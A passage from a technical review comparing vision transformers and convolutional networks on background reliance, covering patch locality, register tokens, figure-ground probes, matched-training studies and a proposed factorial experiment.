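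Some units responded to backgrounds. The generated image for one unit in the fifth layer resembled gravel, and the photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road. The unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Another unit, in the sixth layer, responded to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, it was active only on the background.

These units show that the ViT represents the background separately from the animal, but not that it uses the background to choose a label. A unit can respond strongly to gravel and have no effect on the prediction if later layers don't use its output. To measure its effect, researchers would have to switch the unit off and count how many predictions change. Ghiasi and colleagues note that CNNs detect background features too, so the presence of background units doesn't distinguish the two families. Their evidence for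 a difference comes from the masking test, where the ViTs were better at classifying from backgrounds alone.

### Patch features stay local

The activation maps of the gravel and snow units are surprisingly precise for a network with global attention. If attention mixed the whole scene into every token, a gravel unit might also be active on the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features were active near the matching image content in every layer except the last.

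Researchers blacked out patches in the photographs that activated each unit most. They first removed all the patches where the unit was inactive, then a growing share of those where it was active. In every layer except the last, the unit's activity fell roughly in proportion to the number of active patches removed. The remaining patches evidently stayed active without the others, so their features came mainly from their own content.

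Raghu and colleagues found a likely reason for this. A ViT's skip connections carry each token past a layer and add the layer's output to it. Self-attention in the later layers gathers information from across the image, but the result is only added to a token that already represents its own patch. When they measured effective receptive fields before this addition, the later attention layers depended on much of the image. After the addition, the patch at the centre again had a much stronger influence than the rest.

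The skip connections carry the class token almost unchanged through the first half of the ViT, while the patch tokens change a lot. In the second half, the class token changes rapidly and the patch tokens change little, so most of the information from the patches seems to enter the class token late.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested how late the class token can collect information from the patches. In the first 11 of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks, they let the patches attend only to one another. For the last block, they inserted a class token computed without any image, so it was the same for every photograph. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. For most photographs, one block was enough for the class token to collect the information needed for the label.

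They also applied the final classification layer to individual patch tokens instead of the class token, without retraining it. Accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. Because almost any patch token could replace the class token, they concluded that the last block mixes all the tokens, much as a CNN averages its feature maps at the end.

This weakens the claim that ViTs blend object and scene throughout the network. In this ViT, most patches keep their own content until the last block, and a CNN also combines all positions at the end. But the patches could still exchange information in all 11 earlier blocks, so the class token's isolation alone isn't evidence against earlier blending. The evidence for separation comes from the activation maps and the patch-removal test, and neither would detect small amounts of background information in the object's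 tokens. Aniraj and colleagues' masking experiment on bird images suggests that some background information does reach those tokens, since removing the background before it entered the ViT worked better than removing background tokens at the end.

Researchers disagree about what patch tokens encode in a ViT's last block. Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens in ViTs trained with a class token still matched their own image locations there. Their small classifiers trained on single patch tokens also did poorly, which conflicts with the 75.75% accuracy that Ghiasi and colleagues report. But Raghu and colleagues trained these classifiers on only ten images per class and used a different ViT, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

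Training may explain part of the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues trained another ViT to predict the label from the average of its patch tokens, as a ResNet does with its final features. This ViT's tokens were much less tied to their locations, and individual tokens were much more useful for classification. Whether a ViT's final patch features are local depends partly on how it produces the label during training.

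### Register tokens

A few patches don't follow the local pattern. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024) found that ViTs trained with and without labels produce some tokens with unusually long vectors (high norms). These tokens appear mainly in background areas with little information. The ViT reuses them for internal computations, apparently because it loses little by overwriting what those patches contain.

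Later work supports the idea that these tokens store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers trained on individual high-norm tokens did better than those trained on ordinary patch tokens. They also traced the high norms to a small set of units in models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and could move the high-norm tokens to randomly chosen patches by changing these units' activations.

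Attention maps are hard to interpret because they don't show whether a ViT is using the content of a patch or information about the whole image stored in that patch's token. For example, a map might show strong attention to a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. The ViT may be using the sky as evidence for the label, or the token at that position may hold a summary of the whole image, including the aeroplane. In the second case, the content of the sky may be irrelevant to the label.

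Changing the pixels of that patch may not show whether the ViT relies on the sky either. If the patch is made noisy or black, the ViT might store the same information in another patch and give the same label. If the label changes, the cause could be losing the sky or disrupting the stored information. Changing the whole background in many photographs, as ImageNet-9 does, is a better test because it doesn't depend on which patch stores the information.

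Darcet and colleagues' solution is to add register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't belong to any part of the image. The ViT can then store its information there instead of in the background. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, according to *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They greatly improved the feature maps that an object-finding algorithm computes from DeiT III (a later version of DeiT) and DINOv2, but made less difference for a CLIP model.

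Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar result without retraining. They added one empty token to a trained ViT and moved the high-norm activations into it. In three tests, linear classifiers scored 84.5%, 99.1% and 93.0% using this token, and 84.5%, 99.2% and 92.8% using the original high-norm patch tokens. The information evidently doesn't have to be stored in a background patch, since a token outside the image holds it equally well.

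How common these tokens are depends on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has about four per image on a 14×14 grid, whether or not they store anything unusual. Attention maps from different generations of ViT may also not be comparable, because newer designs such as *ViT-5* (2026) include four registers by default.

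### Separating figure from ground

If a network relies less on the background because it can tell object and background apart, its features should contain that distinction. *Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images* (2026) tests this in 25 ViTs. The title refers to Gestalt psychology, the study of how people organise what they see into wholes, including how they separate a figure from the ground behind it.

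The researchers froze each ViT and trained a probe, a simple classifier that labels each patch as foreground or background from its token. For a patch at row i and column j with feature vector f, the probe calculates the probability of foreground as

$$p=\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}f+b_{ij}\right)$$

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w are the same everywhere, but each position has its own constant b. This matters because objects are usually near the centre of a photograph, and a probe could score well from position alone. The separate constants give the probe this knowledge from the start, so any further gain has to come from the features.

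On photographs with a single main object, position alone gave 79.8% accuracy, while the probes reached 95.8% to 98.2%. Every ViT's features clearly distinguished object from background, though the task was easier than drawing a full outline because the researchers left out patches that contained both.

The researchers then used artificial images to find out which cues the features represent. Random textures and colours filled the two regions, so only shape could identify the figure. Humans tend to perceive surrounded, convex and symmetrical regions as figures. The table gives the range of accuracy across the 25 ViTs, with the accuracy from position alone in brackets.

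| Cue | Probe trained on photographs | Probe trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounded region | 78.7–98.6 (72.1) | 96.7–99.9 (76.0) |
| Convex region | 55.5–73.0 (53.1) | 87.9–97.7 (58.2) |
| Symmetrical region | 50.1–56.7 (50.1) | 60.7–81.8 (47.6) |

A network can contain information that has little influence on a particular output, as is the case with convexity. A probe trained to find convex regions did so with at least 87.9% accuracy in every ViT, so the features contain this cue. But the probes that separated objects from backgrounds in photographs made little use of it, and the best of them scored only 73.0%. A ViT's classification layer could likewise make no use of the distinction between object and background.

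Comparing these results with Waterbirds suggests that one network can separate object from background better than another and still rely more on the background. The base and large DeiT III models had probe accuracies of 97.9% and 98.2% on photographs, while the DINOv2 models of the same sizes scored 96.2% and 96.8%. In the Waterbirds study that tested several kinds of transformer, however, DINOv2's worst-group accuracy was more than 20 points higher than DeiT's. The comparison is loose, because DeiT III uses a newer training recipe than the DeiT in that study. In the RIVAL10 test, similarly, saliency maps centred on the object didn't guarantee a high RFS.

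Where in the network the information appears may matter more. The probes worked best on intermediate layers, typically about 60% of the way through the network. The DINO models kept nearly all of this information up to the last layer, while models trained in other ways lost more of it. A classifier that uses only the final features may therefore ignore the background more easily with DINOv2 than with DeiT, but this would need a direct test.

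All 25 models were ViTs, so the probes can't show whether CNNs separate figure from ground less well. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) finds that the features of one CNN, a ConvNeXt trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, also distinguish objects from backgrounds in ordinary photographs, even though the network was given no object outlines during training.

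## Comparisons that match data, training or accuracy

In most of the tests so far, the transformers and CNNs differed in training data, augmentation or accuracy as well as in architecture. A matched comparison holds one or more of these factors equal. Researchers have run several such comparisons, but few tested background reliance.

### What researchers can match

| Held equal | What can still differ |
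|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Augmentation, length of training, size, accuracy |
| Training recipe | How well the recipe suits each network |
| Number of weights | Computation per image, accuracy |
| Computation per image | Number of weights, accuracy |
| Accuracy | The size, data or training needed to reach it |

Two networks with about the same number of weights can perform very differently. Pinto and colleagues give the example of ViT-L/32, with about 307 million weights, and ViT-L/16, with 305 million. ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 about 61 billion, because its smaller patches produce four times as many tokens and each token passes through the same layers. Pinto and colleagues found that ViTs with 32-pixel patches always did worse than those with 16-pixel patches, although both use the same self-attention.

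Using the same training recipe for both networks can also be unfair, because a method that helps one may harm the other. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) switched ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimizer normally used to train transformers, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4%. Conversely, in an experiment with adversarial training, a small DeiT transformer lost 6.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images when they trained it with a typical CNN recipe.

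Comparing networks of equal accuracy removes the general advantage of a stronger network, which made Model B look less dependent on the background in the cow-and-boat example. But if self-attention reduces background reliance by making a network more accurate, the comparison also leaves out that part of its benefit.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with DeiT-S (about 22 million). They trained both on ImageNet-1k alone for 100 passes through the data. Each network first used its own training recipe, and the two reached almost the same accuracy. They then gave ResNet-50 the DeiT recipe, searched for a better one, and used distillation to train each network on the other's outputs.

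The table gives accuracy, except for ImageNet-C, where the score is an error rate relative to a baseline network, so lower is better. ImageNet-C contains photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather and similar effects. Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet images redrawn in the style of paintings.

| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
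| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |

DeiT-S did better than every version of ResNet-50 on all three altered or difficult sets. Distillation didn't make ResNet-50 as robust, and DeiT-S kept most of its robustness when it was distilled from a ResNet. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture was the main cause.

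Their results are better evidence for an effect of architecture than for an effect of attention itself. They also built a hybrid that passes the features of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. With the same recipe, the hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, while DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 7.7 and 4.8 points. Adding transformer layers therefore closed about half the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, but only a seventh of it on ImageNet-A. The transformer part of the hybrid was smaller than DeiT-S, which may explain some of the shortfall. DeiT may also benefit from a feature the hybrid lacks, such as cutting the original image into patches.

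ImageNet-A, a collection of ResNet errors, also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

None of the three sets isolates the effect of the background. ImageNet-A may contain objects in unusual places, but its photographs are difficult for many other reasons. ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet change the object and the background together.

Another test by Bai and colleagues is slightly closer to a test of misleading backgrounds. An attacker adds four textured patches that are designed to cause errors and cover at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding random changes of colour and geometry raised it to 52.4%, so augmentation was enough to remove the transformer's lead. However, the patches can cover the object as well as the background, so this is partly a test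 of how the models handle masked objects.

### The dispute over the recipe

Pinto and colleagues objected that Bai and colleagues had matched the networks by weakening the transformer. DeiT normally trains for 300 passes through the data, with random erasing and two other methods that Bai and colleagues' shorter recipe left out. The shorter recipe lowered DeiT-S's accuracy more than ResNet-50's. With 300 passes, DeiT-S gained 3.1 points on ImageNet, reaching 79.9%, while ResNet-50 gained 1.2. Pinto and colleagues argued that results from the shorter recipe have limited value for someone choosing the best available network.

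Their objection affects the size of the difference more than its direction, because DeiT did better despite any handicap. Bai and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the full recipe, using larger ResNets to keep accuracy similar.

| Test, after 300 passes | ResNet-101 | DeiT-S | ResNet-200 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
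| ImageNet-C error | 45.8 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.9 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 17.9 |

The transformers still did better, but DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 9.0 over ResNet-50 in the first experiment. Matching accuracy meant comparing DeiT-S with a network that has about twice as many weights.

The choice of CNN is a more serious limitation. ResNet differs from DeiT in its first layer, filter size, normalisation and many other details, so training the two identically can show that the designs differ in robustness, but not which part of the design is responsible.

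### A ResNet with parts from a transformer

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of transformers make them robust. Two of the researchers had worked on the earlier comparison, but the new study reached the opposite conclusion about attention. The team trained CNNs with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept the computation per image close to that of DeiT-S.

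They started from ResNets with updated building blocks and made three changes:

- The first layer cuts the image into separate 16-pixel squares, as in ViT.
- The filters grow from 3×3 to as much as 11×11.
- Each block has one normalisation layer and one activation layer instead of three of each. Normalisation rescales the features, and activation applies a simple nonlinear function.

The table follows one of their four CNN designs. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes.

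| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Updated ResNet | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| With 16-pixel patches only | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| With fewer layers only | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| With all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

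The final CNN and the other three designs all beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests without any self-attention, and results varied little across three training runs. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need self-attention for this kind of robustness.

Patches alone improved every robustness score but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points, so higher accuracy can't explain the result either. Using a stack of 3×3 filters as the first layer instead preserved more of the ordinary accuracy but improved robustness less on all four tests.

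The comparison may still favour the CNNs somewhat. Wang and colleagues chose the positions of the remaining layers by trial and error, apparently using the same test sets as for the final scores, and DeiT-S was not tuned this way.

They didn't test backgrounds, although their networks would suit such a test. The final CNNs and DeiT-S both begin by dividing the image into the same 16-pixel squares, so a mask aligned to that grid would leave the same squares intact for both. That would remove one of the main problems with comparing ResNet-50 and ViT on masked images.

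### Changing only the filter size

To study filter size, Chen and colleagues replaced the large filters in RepLKNet-31B with 3×3 filters and trained the new network, RepLKNet-3B, with the same augmentation and schedule.

| Measure | RepLKNet-31B | ViT-B | RepLKNet-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 29.4 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy | 49.2 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 43.9 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
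| Points lost at 50% salient drop | 25.1 | 44.4 | 61.8 |

With small filters, the loss from hiding salient squares rose from 25.1 to 61.8 points. This 36.7-point increase within one CNN design is almost twice the difference between RepLKNet-31B and ViT-B. ViT-B falls between the two CNNs on all four measures. The results fit the receptive-field account, in which a layer's reach matters more than whether it uses attention.

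The two RepLKNets may not have been pretrained on the same data, however. RepLKNet-31B was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they ran their filter-size experiments on ImageNet-1k. If that includes RepLKNet-3B, some of its losses come from having less data. They also don't report RepLKNet-3B's ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which was probably lower than RepLKNet-31B's. Reducing the filter size also made the network smaller, because a 31×31 filter has 961 weights per channel and a 3×3 filter has nine.

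In a second, clearer experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the tiny ConvNeXt on ImageNet-1k for 120 passes with each of five filter sizes, changing nothing else.

| Filter size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.20 | 28.87 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.76 | 29.86 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.89 | 30.97 |
| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.20 | 31.34 |
| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.71 | 31.77 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in filter size, both on ImageNet's ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-A's difficult ones. For each point gained on ImageNet, the network gained about 2.5 points on ImageNet-A as filters grew from 3×3 to 13×13, and about 2.7 as they grew from 13×13 to 51×51. Because this ratio barely changed, the improvement on ImageNet-A may just reflect a better network. The ratio for ImageNet-R rose from about 1.1 to about 2.7, but the later figure is based on an ImageNet gain of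 only 0.3 points.

The gains probably level off because the feature maps are small. For a 224-pixel image, the maps in ConvNeXt's four stages are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide. A filter 13 positions wide covers the whole last map from any position, and one 27 wide covers the whole third map. Filters wider than 27 can extend the reach only in the first two stages.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure BG-Gap in either experiment, so it is unknown whether RepLKNet-31B's small gap on ImageNet-9 would have grown with 3×3 filters. Salient drop can't replace this measurement, because a model may score well on it by using the background.

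### Pairs with equal accuracy

Another approach is to compare existing networks that are equally accurate. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared the base-size ConvNeXt with a base-size DeiT III. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, have nearly 90 million weights and reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The paper also compares CLIP versions of the two architectures, trained on the same 400 million captioned images. The ConvNeXt version scored 66.3% and the ViT version 67.0%.

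To analyse errors, they used ImageNet-X, in which annotators marked how photographs differ from typical examples of their class. Its 16 factors include pose, style, objects that block the view, and background. For each factor, the researchers calculated

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on photographs with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all photographs}}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that errors are one and a half times as common as usual, so the error rate of a network with 85.5% accuracy would rise from 14.5% to about 21.8%. Ratios can mislead when overall accuracy differs, because a weak network may have a low ratio but many more errors. The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT have the same overall accuracy, so equal ratios mean equal error rates.

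The supervised pair differed clearly only on style and on people blocking the object. The CLIP pair differed on style, darkness and multiple objects. Neither pair differed clearly on background, so unusual backgrounds seem to have caused similar problems for the CNN and the transformer. However, other objects also count as background here, and the CLIP ConvNeXt had a higher error ratio than the CLIP ViT on photographs with multiple objects.

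ImageNet-X uses real photographs, which avoids the artefacts of pasting and masking. But a photograph with an unusual background may also show an unusual pose or a very small object, and the test doesn't change the background while keeping the object the same. Its results are therefore better evidence about errors in ordinary use than about the cause of each error.

Vishniakov and colleagues also enlarged the photographs and kept only the centre, which removes much of the background but can cut off parts of the object. Twofold enlargement leaves a quarter of the original area. The supervised ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and the supervised ViT's by 14.9. In the CLIP pair, ConvNeXt lost 15.9 points and ViT lost 14.5. The CNN's advantage therefore disappeared with CLIP training, even though the architectures were the same.

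The supervised networks had different training recipes, and Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the number or quality of the images each one was trained on.

Equal accuracy on ImageNet also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy elsewhere. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, paired ConvNeXt and Swin models with nearly equal numbers of weights, computation and ImageNet accuracy. They tested the pairs on 272,000 computer-generated images of household objects in a kitchen. The small ConvNeXt and Swin models scored 83.1% and 83.2% on ImageNet, but 27.7% and 22.1% on these images.

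To allow for such differences, they counted only the objects that a network recognised under easy conditions. They then changed one aspect of the scene and measured the share of those objects that the network still recognised. ConvNeXt's share was higher when objects rotated and usually when they shrank. The families were about equal when another object partly blocked the view, except that Swin did better under severe blocking. The kitchen stayed the same throughout, so the results provide little evidence about changed backgrounds.

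The method would work well for backgrounds, though. On ImageNet-9, researchers could take the objects that a network recognises on a same-class background and count how many it still recognises on a random one. This would remove the built-in advantage of a network that starts with fewer correct answers.

### Background tests on similar networks

Malik and colleagues tested ConvNeXt and Swin models of similar size and accuracy on changed backgrounds. They used ImageNet-E, a set of ImageNet photographs with edited backgrounds. One version has random backgrounds, and another has complex textures optimised to cause errors. The last two columns show how much accuracy fell compared with the original photographs.

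| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-E originals | Loss, random background | Loss, optimised background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.87 | 96.09 | 8.00 | 19.21 |
| Swin-T | 80.91 | 95.27 | 9.08 | 23.76 |
| ViT-S | 81.40 | 94.74 | 14.16 | 31.55 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.82 | 96.07 | 7.08 | 17.55 |
| Swin-S | 82.90 | 96.25 | 9.00 | 22.90 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75 | 96.41 | 6.41 | 15.97 |
| Swin-B | 83.08 | 95.95 | 8.08 | 20.86 |
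| ViT-B | 84.40 | 95.66 | 10.78 | 24.38 |

ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S are the best match. Swin-S was slightly more accurate on the original photographs, but its accuracy fell 1.9 points more on random backgrounds and 5.4 points more on optimised ones. The two models' ImageNet accuracies are close to those Ruiz and colleagues list for versions trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so they probably had the same training data. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 4,352 images, which is large enough that chance in selecting the images is unlikely to explain either difference.

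Editing an image's background may disturb some networks more than others, whatever the new background contains. Comparing two edited versions reduces this problem. ConvNeXt-S lost 13.4 points when the backgrounds changed from simple to optimised, and Swin-S lost 17.3. Swin-S also lost more on a second dataset, ImageNet-B. When a generator gave the objects strongly textured surroundings, ConvNeXt-S lost 9.2 points and Swin-S lost 12.9.

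This comparison is the closest existing match between a CNN and a transformer in a direct background test, and the CNN did better. The result doesn't show that convolution is the reason, because the two networks used separately developed training recipes and differ in details besides attention.

The transformers differed even more from one another. ViT-S was more accurate than Swin-T on ImageNet but lost 5.1 points more on random backgrounds. ViT-B lost 10.8 points, about the same as ResNet-50 (10.5), despite its high accuracy, global attention and ImageNet-21k pretraining.

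In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion with an older CNN. They used ImageNet-9 to test DeiT models and a ResNet-50-based BiT, and they also trained a second BiT with DeiT's augmentation. All of these networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

The DeiTs had smaller BG-Gaps than either BiT. Training BiT with DeiT's augmentation made it more accurate on changed backgrounds but widened its BG-Gap. It also widened the difference in accuracy between images with same-class backgrounds and those in Mixed-Next, a version of ImageNet-9 in which the background always conflicts with the object. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the transformers' weaker background bias comes from their architecture.

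Their result counts against the idea that DeiT's augmentation alone explains its smaller gap, but it doesn't establish architecture as the cause. DeiT-S was more accurate than both BiTs on ordinary photographs, and the researchers report matching only the augmentation, not the rest of the training recipe. BiT also lacks the design changes that made Wang and colleagues' CNNs more robust. The study compares DeiT with one ResNet-like CNN, so its result may not apply to ConvNeXt.

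The large DeiT lost about 2 points less than the base-size DeiT when backgrounds changed, although their ordinary accuracy was almost the same. Matching networks on accuracy therefore doesn't remove every effect of size.

Changing the attention mechanism within one transformer design can also affect background reliance. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) compares three ViT-S/16 models with different attention mechanisms. One mechanism, designed to focus attention more sharply, gave higher accuracy than standard attention on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, with competitive accuracy on ImageNet. This comparison gives more direct evidence than one between DeiT and BiT that attention affects background reliance. It doesn't show whether attention is better or worse than convolution, because all three models are transformers.

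### Networks with the same teacher

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, offers another way to match training, because its smaller ViTs and its ConvNeXts learned from the same teacher. The teacher is a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained on roughly 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The ConvNeXts have 29 million to 198 million weights. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), which uses them as frozen networks, reports that they keep their convolutional design and gain no self-attention from the teacher.

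A student ViT and a student ConvNeXt of similar size from *DINOv3* (2025) would be useful to compare on ImageNet-9 or Waterbirds. The paper reports robustness tests on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, drawings and several other sets, but none that changes only the background. No study published since appears to have run a background test on these pairs.

Both students learn from a transformer, so the ConvNeXt may copy some of its teacher's use of backgrounds. Equal scores could therefore mean that architecture doesn't matter, or that the teacher made the students alike. A difference between the students would be easier to interpret. Bai and colleagues' distilled ResNet-50 didn't acquire DeiT's robustness, which suggests that copying has limits. Wang and colleagues' improved CNNs were about equally robust with and without a DeiT teacher.

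### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have trained vision transformers and convolutional networks from random weights on ImageNet with the same training recipe and then measured background reliance with a controlled test. Bai et al. and Wang et al. matched the training but didn't test background reliance. Zhang et al. did, but matched only the augmentation. Jain et al. trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the same simple augmentation, but mainly tested how the networks handle missing image regions.

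A better experiment would vary attention and reach separately. It could use four versions of one network, with the same first layer, stages and normalisation:

| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 7×7 filters | 31×31 filters |
| Self-attention | 7×7 windows | 28×28 windows |

Researchers could adjust the number of layers to keep computation equal, as Wang and colleagues did. They would train each of the four versions with and without erasing and mixing augmentation, and with ImageNet-1k alone or with ImageNet-21k pretraining, which gives 16 conditions. Five training runs per condition, each with a different random seed, would make 80 runs.

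Every version should have the same tuning budget. Researchers should choose settings by accuracy on ordinary photographs and run the background tests only at the end. Otherwise they might tune one family to those tests, or repeat the problem of using a training recipe that suits only one network.

The outcome Y could be BG-Gap, RFS or the share of correct predictions that survive a change of background. A simple statistical model would be

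$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_A A+\beta_R R+\beta_T T+\beta_D D+\beta_{AT}AT+\beta_{AD}AD+\varepsilon$$

Here A stands for attention or convolution, R for wide or narrow reach, T for augmentation and D for pretraining data. Each takes the value +½ or −½, so β_A is the average difference between attention and convolution across the other conditions. The AT and AD terms measure how much that difference depends on augmentation and pretraining data, and ε is the remaining variation. A fuller model would include the other combinations.

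Because the factors are crossed, all 80 runs contribute to every main comparison. Suppose BG-Gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one attention network and one convolutional network, the standard error of the difference is √2 ≈ 1.4 points, so only a difference of at least about 2.8 points would be distinguishable from chance. With 40 runs of each, the standard error is √(2/40) ≈ 0.22 points, and a difference of about 0.45 would be detectable. More seeds don't reduce the error from the choice of test images, so the test set should also be larger than ImageNet-9's 4,050 images.

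The researchers should fit the model twice, once as written and once with ordinary ImageNet accuracy as a covariate. The first fit estimates the whole effect of attention, including any effect through better accuracy. The second estimates the difference between networks of equal accuracy. If β_A is large in the first and close to zero in the second, attention may reduce background reliance mainly by making the network better overall, though another property of the network could both raise accuracy and reduce background reliance.

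The three accounts predict different results. If self-attention is the cause, β_A should be clearly different from zero at both reaches. If the receptive field is the cause, β_R should be large and the 31×31 filters should do about as well as the 28×28 windows. If training is the cause, β_T and β_D should be much larger than β_A or β_R. A large β_AD would mean the effect of attention depends on the amount of pretraining data, as Ghosal and colleagues suggested.
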